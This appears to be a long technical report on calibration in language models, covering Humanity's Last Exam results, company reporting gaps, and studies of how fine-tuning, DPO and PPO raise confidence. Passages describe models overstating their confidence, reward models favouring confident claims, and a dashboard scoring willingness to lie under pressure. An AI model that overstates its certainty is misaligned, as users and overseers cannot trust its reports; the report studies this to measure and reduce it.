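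Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration error. In December 2026, the second- and third-place models on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard both had an accuracy of about 46.5%, within 0.1 points of each other. One had a calibration error of 20, the lowest on the leaderboard, and the other had 51. Among models with accuracies between 18% and 21%, calibration errors ranged from 34 to 71.

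The most accurate model's calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam* has fallen over time. When the test came out, models typically had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80. In August 2025, according to Scale AI, the most accurate model scored 25.3% with a calibration error of 50. By December 2026, the leader scored 54.8% with a calibration error of 39.

Most of this improvement may come from higher accuracy. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its root-mean-square error, which gives a maximum of about 75% for the 2025 leader and 94% for the 2026 one. These upper limits easily allow confidence to have risen along with accuracy, but they don't show that it did.

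The way the organisers chose the questions also makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. The organisers kept a question only if several leading models of the time got it wrong or, if it was multiple-choice, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 of them wrong. If the organisers keep only those 200, the model will have an accuracy of 0% and an average confidence of 80%. The effect is weaker for newer models that weren't used in the selection, but it remains because different models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

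Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because when the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer with 95% confidence is scored as confidently mistaken. According to the Wikipedia article, a July 2025 investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The test's creators partly replicated this finding. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, which also replaces some easy questions with harder ones. Its scores will therefore not be comparable with older results.

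### What companies report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine public reports, which cover GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and OLMo 3. All nine reports give results on dozens of ability and safety tests.

Neither this review, published in September 2026, nor the larger one by Hu and colleagues covers models newer than the GPT-5.5 generation, so it is unclear whether the latest reports have the same gap.

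The extra work of measuring calibration hardly justifies leaving it out, because companies already mark the answers on most of the tests they report. For a multiple-choice test, a company can read its own model's label probabilities even if it doesn't offer them to customers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result come with a calibration score, and that reviewers treat a missing score like missing basic training settings.

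Outside organisations fill part of the gap. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a dashboard in late 2025 on which the organisation tests leading models itself. The dashboard's risk index averages six measures, including calibration on Humanity's Last Exam, resistance to jailbreaks and willingness to lie under pressure, so a model can get a good overall score while being badly overconfident. The December leaderboard from Scale Labs gave an accuracy but no calibration error for two of its 55 entries, including Claude Sonnet 5.5.

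Companies' calibration figures would be more useful if all companies used the same confidence score. Otherwise each could choose the score that makes its model look best, and the table of commercial models shows how much that choice can matter.

### A fair comparison between an open and a closed model

Comparing an open model with a closed one requires the usual steps for reporting ECE and some further precautions, mainly because the tester can see and control much less of the closed model.

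1. **Use a confidence score that both models can give.** Answer agreement and stated confidence both work. Comparing gpt-oss's label probabilities with a closed model's stated confidence would make gpt-oss look worse for reasons that have nothing to do with its being open.
2. **Fix the versions and settings.** Use a dated version name where the company offers one. Wang and colleagues requested "mistral-large-latest", a name that can refer to a different model a few months later. Run both models at a temperature of 1, since recent Claude models accept nothing lower, and report how much reasoning each was allowed.
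3. **Choose questions without reference to either model's mistakes.** Unpublished questions are best, because either model may have seen published ones in training. Include easy questions as well as hard ones, so that the result doesn't depend on a single level of difficulty.
4. **Collect and mark the answers in the same way.** For agreement, 20 answers to each of 1,000 questions would allow ten for choosing the answer and ten for measuring confidence in it. That means 20,000 answers from each model. The judge shouldn't know which model wrote an answer.
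5. **Count refusals separately.** A model that refuses the hardest questions will look better on the rest, so report how many questions each model lost.
6. **Take accuracy into account.** Report each model's average confidence next to its accuracy. If their accuracies are far apart, add another open model that is closer to the closed one.
7. **Put an interval on the difference.** In each bootstrap round, draw one set of questions, calculate both models' ECEs on it and subtract one from the other. If the middle 95% of these differences includes zero, the data don't show which model is better calibrated.

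The tester can then calculate the open model's token probabilities as a separate result. If these are better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, that is a practical reason to choose an open model, since a closed one may not provide them.

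## Testing a model before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version avoids most of the problems of comparing models from different companies. Both versions share a design and a pretraining run, so any change in calibration comes from the later training or from how the tester asks the questions, and a good test separates these two causes.

### The procedure

1. Give both versions the same questions and mark the answers the same way. Include questions that resemble the tuning data and questions that don't, because the harm may appear only on unfamiliar ones. Use short answers, marked whole, and paragraphs, marked claim by claim.
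2. Put a few worked examples in the prompt, so that the base model knows what form of answer to give.
3. Test the tuned version twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in its chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's. The change from the base model to the tuned model with the plain prompt is the effect of training. Any further change in the chat format is the effect of the format.
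4. For longer answers, also have each version score the other's text. Otherwise a change in confidence may only reflect a change in what the model writes.
5. Report average confidence and accuracy as well as expected calibration error (ECE).
6. When running the fine-tuning yourself, save a copy of the model after each pass through the data and test every copy.

The worked examples in step 2 matter more than they might seem to. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, split the probability of an answer into two parts:

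$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{format}) \times P(\text{format})$$

A base model can look badly underconfident on multiple-choice questions because it often doesn't reply with a letter. Suppose it would choose option A with a probability of 0.70 if it had to reply with a letter, but has only a 0.20 chance of replying with one. The tester then reads a probability of 0.14 for "A". He et al. found this pattern in base Llama models given no examples. With five examples, the models nearly always replied with a letter, and their probabilities were well calibrated. A tester who leaves out the examples could conclude that fine-tuning improved calibration, when fine-tuning had only taught the model to reply with a letter.

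### Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-13B

Liu and colleagues compared LLaMA with Vicuna, its fine-tuned version, and found early evidence that fine-tuning can harm calibration on free text. The average ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.211 on phrases, from 0.118 to 0.206 on sentences and from 0.181 to 0.222 on paragraphs. The table gives the results for each task, with accuracy measured on the half of the answers each model was most confident about.

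| Task | LLaMA-13B accuracy | Vicuna-13B accuracy | LLaMA-13B ECE | Vicuna-13B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 40.2% | 24.6% | 0.123 | 0.204 |
| SciQ | 79.6% | 67.8% | 0.117 | 0.244 |
| TriviaQA | 56.4% | 46.4% | 0.133 | 0.186 |
| TruthfulQA | 36.2% | 55.2% | 0.121 | 0.200 |
| WikiQA | 34.7% | 42.1% | 0.114 | 0.211 |
| BioGen | 27.5% | 38.0% | 0.128 | 0.229 |
| WikiGen | 77.3% | 82.2% | 0.124 | 0.168 |
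| QAMPARI | 29.3% | 30.5% | 0.291 | 0.268 |

On the three phrase tasks, Vicuna was less accurate than LLaMA, which could account for much of its higher ECE. Lower accuracy can't explain the results for longer answers, because Vicuna was more accurate on all five of those tasks. Its ECE was still higher on four of them, and lower only on the lists in QAMPARI. If both models were overconfident on biographies, and overall accuracy rose about as much as accuracy on the confident half, then average confidence must have risen by about 20 points.

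Results from He and colleagues make it unlikely that this was specific to one model or one confidence score. They measured confidence with label probabilities on seven multiple-choice tasks, and every Vicuna model they tested had a higher average ECE than the LLaMA model it was fine-tuned from.

But one pair of models can't show which feature of the conversations or the training settings was at fault. Finding the cause requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

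### Six newer pairs, with and without the chat format

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of training from that of the chat format. They measured the probabilities that six base models and their instruction-tuned versions assigned to the answer labels on MMLU questions. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE.

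| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8%, 0.066 | 68.8%, 0.118 | 69.1%, 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0%, 0.057 | 78.6%, 0.080 | 79.3%, 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7%, 0.043 | 69.8%, 0.240 | 73.0%, 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4%, 0.040 | 82.1%, 0.113 | 83.2%, 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5%, 0.062 | 57.0%, 0.384 | 58.1%, 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0%, 0.103 | 74.4%, 0.223 | 74.5%, 0.245 |

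On average, training raised ECE from 0.062 to 0.193, and the chat format raised it further to 0.220, so training accounts for about five-sixths of the total increase. The effect of the chat format varied by model family, though. It raised ECE about as much as training did in both Llama models, but hardly at all in Qwen3 4B. Every tuned model was more accurate than its base version, so loss of knowledge can't explain the higher ECE.

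The paper's ECE and Brier scores don't fit its description of them as covering all four options. Gemma 3 4B was right 58.1% of the time in the chat format, with a Brier score of 0.416 and an ECE of 0.421. At that accuracy, a Brier score over all four options couldn't be higher than about 0.35. The figures make sense if they cover only the chosen answer. In that case, the ECE is about as high as an overconfident model with this accuracy can get, so Gemma must have given nearly every answer it chose a probability close to 1.

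The sample also seems small. Of the 18 accuracy figures, 15 are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test of 285 questions, perhaps five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.05 by chance. Most of the base models are therefore hard to distinguish from perfectly calibrated ones. The small changes in Llama 3.1 70B could be noise, but the increases in the Qwen and Gemma models are too large to be noise.

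Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed the models each of the four options in turn and asked how confident they were that it was correct. Since three-quarters of these answers are wrong, a model that was certain of everything would have an ECE of 0.75. When Gemma 3 4B stated a percentage, its ECE rose from 0.46 before tuning to 0.71 after, close to that figure. On P(True), its ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.58 with the plain prompt and 0.65 in the chat format. The tuned versions did worse than the base versions with every way of asking, though the chat format lowered ECE on P(True) in three of the six pairs.

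All six tuned models are finished assistants, so the table doesn't isolate supervised fine-tuning from the preference and reward training that usually follows it.

### More confidence in an answer presented as its own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that a model trusts an answer more when the conversation shows it as the model's own. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn or in the user's turn and then asked the model how confident it was. Placing the answer in the assistant's turn raised average confidence and ECE on MMLU by these amounts:

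| Way of asking | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.16 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Percentage | +0.18 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +0.27 | +0.26 | +0.22 | +0.11 |

The size of the effect varied widely. When models chose a phrase, Qwen3 30B's confidence rose by 46 points and Llama 3.1 70B's by less than 3. On average, the effect also appeared on grade-school maths, MMLU questions without options, and TruthfulQA.

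Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the model was asked, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's turn, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's turn.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, would produce the opposite results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since it would otherwise have given a different one. That evidence was false in this experiment, because the testers put all four options into the assistant's turn, one at a time, and the model would have chosen at most one of them.

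The two prompts differed in wording as well as in which turn contained the answer. When asking for a percentage, the testers wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, and the opening instructions also differed. Kim and Kang's experiment showed that wording alone can change confidence a great deal, so it may explain some of the effect. A cleaner test would keep the wording the same and move only the answer.

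Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the model's answer in the user's turn when asking for its confidence. This usually lowers ECE, but mainly by lowering confidence in both right and wrong answers, so it would worsen the calibration of an underconfident model.

### Why the same loss can do harm

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same next-token loss as pretraining, and that loss favours calibrated probabilities. But the loss is computed only on the training examples, so it does not directly push a model to stay calibrated on anything else.

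Suppose a base model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.70 on two kinds of question. That answer is right 95% of the time on the questions in the tuning data, which are easy, and 70% of the time on other questions. The table shows the average loss if the model keeps its confidence at 0.70 or raises it to 0.95.

| Questions | Leading answer right | Loss at 0.70 | Loss at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
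| In the tuning data | 95% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Others | 70% | 0.61 | 0.93 |

Raising confidence on all questions halves the loss on the tuning data but makes the model badly overconfident on questions unlike that data. A developer who watches only the training loss will see an improvement. The model could learn to be more confident only on questions like those in the tuning data, which would do no harm, but the loss does not favor this over the simpler change of raising confidence in general.

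He and colleagues tested what a network learns in this situation. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on an artificial multiple-choice task in which the question names an English word and the model has to pick the matching option. The model was right about 70% of the time before training. The answers had the form "(A)", which allowed the researchers to calculate the loss on different tokens:

- on the opening bracket only, which teaches the format;
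- on the letter only, which teaches the model to choose;
- on both.

They then tested the models on MMLU, which covers subjects such as law and medicine and is unrelated to the word-matching task. The model that had learned only the format had about the same accuracy, ECE and confidence as the base model with worked examples. The other two were overconfident. Training on the choices in the simple word-matching task had raised their confidence on MMLU as well.

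This is the best evidence here that narrow data can do harm, because the researchers controlled exactly what the model learned. It comes from one small model, though, and He and colleagues say it isn't clear how to separate format from content in free text. It also doesn't mean all supervised fine-tuning causes overconfidence. When they tracked Mistral 7B as it was trained into the assistant Zephyr, its confidence on MMLU stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply only during preference training. In a LLaMA 7B model trained under a different programme, confidence rose at both stages.

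### Which tuning data does more harm

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on two sets of instructions and responses, Alpaca and OpenAssistant, cut to the same size. Alpaca's makers had an OpenAI model expand 175 tasks written by people into 52,000 examples. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues tested the resulting models on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

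Full fine-tuning harmed calibration most with Alpaca and less with OpenAssistant. Zhu and colleagues think this is because Alpaca's responses are less varied. When they plotted the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters and OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. They admit that this explanation rests mostly on intuition. The two datasets also differ in topics, style and who wrote them, so the experiment shows that the choice of data matters but not which property is responsible.

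Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared Alpaca with two newer collections, Tulu 3 and OpenHermes. These are the ECEs on MMLU after ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.071 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 | 0.341 | 0.353 |

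Alpaca was again the worst for two of the three models. Each model's accuracy varied by less than 3 points between datasets, so accuracy explains little of the difference. Synthetic text doesn't seem to be the problem, because OpenHermes also consists mostly of text written by models and gave the best results for Mistral and Llama. Variety remains a plausible explanation, although the datasets also differ in size and quality. For Gemma 2 2B, the choice of dataset made almost no difference, which suggests that some models become overconfident whichever of these datasets they are trained on.

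### Languages missing from the tuning data

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds results for the base models. It also provides a good test of whether overconfidence spreads beyond the tuning data, because many of the test languages are unlikely to appear in that data. The table shows average accuracy and ECE on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages.

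| Model | Base | After Tulu 3 | After OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6%, 0.051 | 35.9%, 0.185 | 37.2%, 0.317 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4%, 0.041 | 39.1%, 0.066 | 37.2%, 0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1%, 0.023 | 44.0%, 0.073 | 43.9%, 0.071 |

ECE rose in all six comparisons, slightly in Mistral and greatly in Gemma. The clearest case is Yoruba, a West African language that doesn't appear in the tuning data. After fine-tuning, the models were more confident on Yoruba questions but no more accurate. We would expect this result from the example with two kinds of question if the network learns to be more confident in general.

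On MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages, fine-tuning raised ECE in Gemma and Llama but lowered it in Mistral, from 0.150 to 0.129 with Tulu 3 and to 0.132 with OpenHermes. Mistral's accuracy also rose, from 23.8% to 31.2% with Tulu 3 and to 27.5% with OpenHermes, which may have offset any rise in confidence. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data can therefore improve or worsen ECE, depending on how much the model learns that is useful for the test.

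### Facts the model already knows

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on facts it doesn't know can lead it to make things up. However, *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that such training is better for calibration than training on facts the model already knows.

They used Gekhman's method to sort training questions into known and unknown, by whether the model answered them correctly over repeated attempts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on six equal-sized sets of questions from OpenBookQA, a science test, with the share of known questions ranging from none to all. The more known questions a set contained, the worse the model's calibration was on OpenBookQA and on two other tests. Calibration was already worse with one known question in five than with none.

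The gap opened during training. The model trained on known questions stopped improving in accuracy after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising, whereas accuracy and confidence rose together in the model trained on unknown questions. After 600 steps, the model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% on both its right and wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the other model.

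A simple explanation is that known questions are a biased sample. The model's leading answer is right on nearly all of them, so confidence close to 100% minimises the loss. Because the training data contains hardly any questions on which the model would be confidently wrong, fine-tuning does little to make it more cautious. Training on unknown questions does penalise confident mistakes, at least until the model has memorised the answers.

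This finding is compatible with Gekhman's, because a model that has learned many unfamiliar facts may give more wrong answers and still be well calibrated if its confidence also falls.

Deleting the known questions does not always improve calibration. When Wang, Shi and colleagues removed 25% of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA. Their models had already been instruction-tuned, so the effect on a base model could be different.

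### Repeated passes and the amount of training

Developers often make several passes through a small tuning dataset. On the first pass, each example is new to the model, so the loss is a fair test of its probabilities. By the third pass, the model may have memorised the reference answers, and it can push the loss towards zero by giving them probabilities close to 1. That confidence is justified on the memorised examples. But if the model can answer only 60% of new questions of this kind and is just as confident on them, its confidence will be about 40 percentage points too high.

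Zhu and colleagues' results fit this account. In almost all of their experiments, calibration got worse from the first pass to the third. After one pass, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, perhaps because it had learned to follow the instructions, but its calibration then deteriorated quickly. Accuracy stayed roughly stable during fine-tuning, so most of the change in calibration must have come from changes in confidence.

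The harm also depended on how much of the network the training could change. Zhu and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA gave better calibration on all three tasks, and further passes over the training data often changed ECE by only about 0.001. This is probably because LoRA leaves the model closer to its calibrated starting point. LoRA doesn't fully prevent the harm, since He and colleagues also used it when they made LLaMA overconfident by training it to match words.

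*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) varied the settings more widely, with six models on translation, reading comprehension and grade-school maths. It uses "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones, which this report calls discrimination. Its measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. From one pass to the next, the measure fell by as much as 0.29. The number of training examples made a significant difference in 31 of 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score, but in only 13 when the researchers fixed the number of training steps. Much of the apparent effect of more data may therefore come from training for longer.

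The paper's main result is that fine-tuning made the ranking worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. That nearly even split is probably misleading. Several of the 12 scores, such as the entropy of the token probabilities, measure uncertainty and should be reversed before being used as measures of confidence. They seem not to have been reversed, since in all 18 pairings of model and task, the changes in ranking for average token probability and average token entropy have opposite signs and almost the same size. Without the reversal, a real improvement would count as an improvement for one score and a deterioration for the other.

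For average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 pairings, and four of the five declines were in maths. The paper also says that fine-tuning makes agreement-based scores underconfident. That claim relies on a measure of disagreement between outputs, so it may have the same problem.

The evidence on token probabilities doesn't depend on the reversed scores. Between the first pass and the end of training, Llama 3.1 8B became more confident while its answer got worse on 51% of reading-comprehension questions, and the reverse happened on 12%. In both reading comprehension and maths, confidence was also slightly higher on questions that resembled the training examples. This supports the idea that familiarity raises confidence whether or not the answer is right.

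### Loss of variety inside the network

Huang, Lu and Zeng propose that fine-tuning affects calibration through the model's features, the numbers that represent each input and from which the model calculates its probabilities. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes these features less varied, so that many of them rise and fall together. If so, the model may lose distinctions that were unnecessary for the tuning data but would have indicated uncertainty on other questions.

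Their argument uses a mathematical bound from earlier work. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{error on tuning data} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \text{other terms}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how independent they are. It is 1 when the features are uncorrelated and approaches 0 as some of them become redundant. For two features with a correlation of 0.2, $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.8 and the middle term is 2.5. With a correlation of 0.9, $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.1 and the term is 20, so less variety allows a larger error.

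The bound is too loose to explain what happens in a language model. The error on the left is a squared distance between two sets of probabilities, so it is at most 2. The middle term is at least $d$, the number of features, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. The inequality therefore holds for that model however varied its features are, and it doesn't imply that calibration will get worse when variety falls.

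The idea may still be right. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning one base model on several datasets, measuring the variety of its features after each pass, and checking whether ECE rises most where variety falls most. They would need to compare runs with the same number of passes, because longer training could reduce variety and raise confidence without one causing the other.

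## How preference and reward training make models overconfident

Supervised fine-tuning harms calibration or barely changes it, depending on the data. The evidence that preference and reward training harm calibration is more consistent, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this.

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI plotted the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D on a subset of MMLU questions against how often those options were correct. The base model's points lay almost exactly on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After the later stages of training, the ECE was 0.074.

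The second figure, an ECE of 0.074, looks small partly because the charts include all four options. If GPT-4 was overconfident in its chosen answers throughout and underconfident in the rest, the ECE over the chosen answers alone would be about 0.15.

The charts cover one model, one type of question and one confidence score. They don't cover stated confidence, free-text answers or a version with supervised fine-tuning alone, so a reader can't tell which stage of training made calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a change in the same direction as GPT-4's in all six of their open-weight pairs.

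### Why maximising reward raises confidence

Reward training raises the probability of answers that score well, and developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The aim is then to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training, $\pi(y)$ is its probability afterwards, $r(y)$ is its average reward, and $b$ is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't help. This requires $r(y) - b \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ to be the same for every answer, which gives

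$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}.$$

$Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r(y)/b}$ and rescales.

Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers each, and it can't tell the questions apart in difficulty. It gives its leading answer a probability of 0.70, and that answer is right 70% of the time, so the model is calibrated. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The leading answer's average reward is then 0.70, and the other answer's is 0.30. With $b$ = 0.1, the leading answer's new probability is

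$$\frac{0.70\,e^{7}}{0.70\,e^{7} + 0.30\,e^{3}} \approx 0.992.$$

The leading answer is still right 70% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 29 points.

Training makes this change because it raises the average reward. A model that samples its answers with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 is right 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 58% of the time, while one that nearly always gives the leading answer is right almost 70% of the time. Next-token loss has the opposite effect because it is lowest at a probability of 0.70, where it averages 0.61, and would be 1.46 at 0.992.

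The same calculation for other starting points shows what happens to the whole range of confidence:

| Confidence and accuracy before | Confidence after, with *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 |
| 0.80 | 0.9994 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 |

Answers that are right 70% of the time and answers that are right 90% of the time both end up with probabilities above 99%. The probabilities keep the same order, however, so the damage in this example is mostly reversible. A temperature of about 5.5 would spread them out again and bring every row to within four percentage points of its original value.

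In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar effect in Anthropic's assistant model, which was trained with human feedback (RLHF). The model looked very miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. This fits the formula with a weaker push, where $b$ is about 0.3 in the two-answer example. They warned that more intensive reward training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

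The derivation describes the end point of ideal training, and real training usually stops earlier. It also assumes that the model learns nothing new about which answers are right. If training raises accuracy, some of the extra confidence is justified.

### Three versions of Mistral 7B

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular form of preference training, trains the model directly on pairs of responses in which people or a judge model chose one over the other, without a separate reward model. It treats $b \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ as the reward. This is the formula above rearranged, apart from a constant for each question, so DPO should sharpen probabilities in the same way.

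*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and one with both this fine-tuning and DPO. It measured confidence as the agreement among 50 sampled answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory that next-token loss favours calibration, since only the DPO stage used a different loss.

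He et al. had found the same turning point using the probabilities of answer options, so the result doesn't depend on one confidence score, but both findings come from the same model family. The supervised and DPO stages also used different training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the loss and the data.

### Reward models that favour stated confidence

So far the reward has accurately marked correctness, but in RLHF it comes from a reward model, which can be systematically wrong. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence.

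They used RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even if the response was the worse one of its original pair. When the better response had a low score and the worse one had a high score, the models rated the worse response higher much more often than they did without scores.

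The origin of this bias is unclear. Leng and colleagues note that the usual training data for reward models seldom includes explicit confidence scores, so the models are unlikely to have learned the bias directly from them. Perhaps the people who rated the training responses preferred a confident tone, and the reward models extended that preference to confidence scores.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B with PPO, the standard algorithm for training against a reward model. In the ordinary run, the prompts never asked for a confidence score. In a second run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model scored the stated confidence along with the answer. The table shows results for questions that the model answered without reasoning. Average confidence is again estimated by adding ECE to accuracy.

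| Test | Measure | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | 71.8% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| | ECE | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| | Average confidence | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | Accuracy | 41.1% | 46.5% | 44.1% |
| | ECE | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| | Average confidence | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| Professional subjects in MMLU | Accuracy | 48.0% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
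| | ECE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| | Average confidence | 91% | 91% | 100% |

Ordinary PPO lowered Llama's ECE in nine of 12 comparisons, which covered six tests with and without reasoning, although the paper's text says that PPO made calibration worse. Estimated average confidence rose in all 12, but only by about one point on average, and higher accuracy usually outweighed the increase. Confidence had little room to rise because it already averaged between 86% and 99% before PPO.

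The second run gives much clearer evidence of harm. Once the reward model could score the stated confidence, average confidence reached 96% to 100% in all 12 comparisons. Stated confidence also became almost useless for finding mistakes. On CommonsenseQA, its AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.51, where 0.50 is chance. In Mistral 7B, which had a different reward model, average confidence on questions answered without reasoning rose by less than three points. The size of the effect therefore seems to vary with the model, the reward model or both.

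This is good evidence that training with a biased reward model can make a language model overstate its confidence. It explains less about the GPT-4 charts, which show the probabilities of answer letters rather than the model's stated confidence.

### Preference collapse

Preference training can also sharpen probabilities when the reward model is accurate, because people disagree. The usual method assumes that the share of people who prefer response A to response B is

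$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the difference in reward is ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equal probability. With $b$ = 1, reward training would raise A's probability to 0.70, matching the raters. With $b$ = 0.1, it would multiply the odds of A by nearly 5,000 and raise A's probability to 0.9998, so the model would almost never give B, even though 30% of people prefer it.

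*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes poor calibration after preference training to this effect, called preference collapse. On factual questions, the neglected alternatives may be correct, so the model becomes overconfident in the answer it favours. In the paper's calibration charts for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the DPO version is the worst calibrated of four. The other three had all received some correction, so the comparison shows that the damage can be repaired, but it does not show that preference collapse caused it.

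Questions without a right answer provide some independent support, because accuracy can't complicate the result. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which Llama 2 13B Chat put more than 60% of its probability on "5" when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Mistral 7B Instruct chose the name "Avery" 40 times as often as it occurs in the US population. Another study they cite found that a model's outputs became less varied at each stage, from supervised fine-tuning to preference training.

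The stage-by-stage result is more useful here because a base model might also have favourite numbers and names. It suggests that supervised fine-tuning contributes to the loss of variety too. Less variety in stories or names doesn't prove that a model has become overconfident about facts, although the same sharpening could cause both.

### Right-or-wrong rewards for reasoning

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems that a program can check, typically with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This training has no raters to disagree and no reward model that might score a confident tone more highly, but Hu and colleagues say that it also degrades calibration because the reward is all-or-nothing. They draw this argument from 2025 work by Damani and colleagues. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution, and a wrong answer gets the same reward whether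 the model stated 50% confidence in it or 99%.

The two-answer example shows how a right-or-wrong reward makes the probability of the answer itself overconfident. By the formula, though, this reward shouldn't change the confidence a model states for a given answer. The replies "17, and I am 95% sure" and "17, and I am 50% sure" earn the same reward, so ideal training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

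If stated confidence rises anyway, the cause must be how the network generalises. One possibility is that replies with high stated confidence tend to be right more often, so training strengthens confident wording along with right answers. The network may then use that wording on questions where it has no good reason to be confident, and the reward doesn't correct this. The small rise in Leng and colleagues' ordinary PPO run, where the prompts didn't ask for confidence, is consistent with this weaker, indirect effect, though that run used a reward model rather than a checker.

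### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, Kalai and colleagues argued more broadly in 2025 that benchmarks encourage models to guess. Most benchmarks give zero for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

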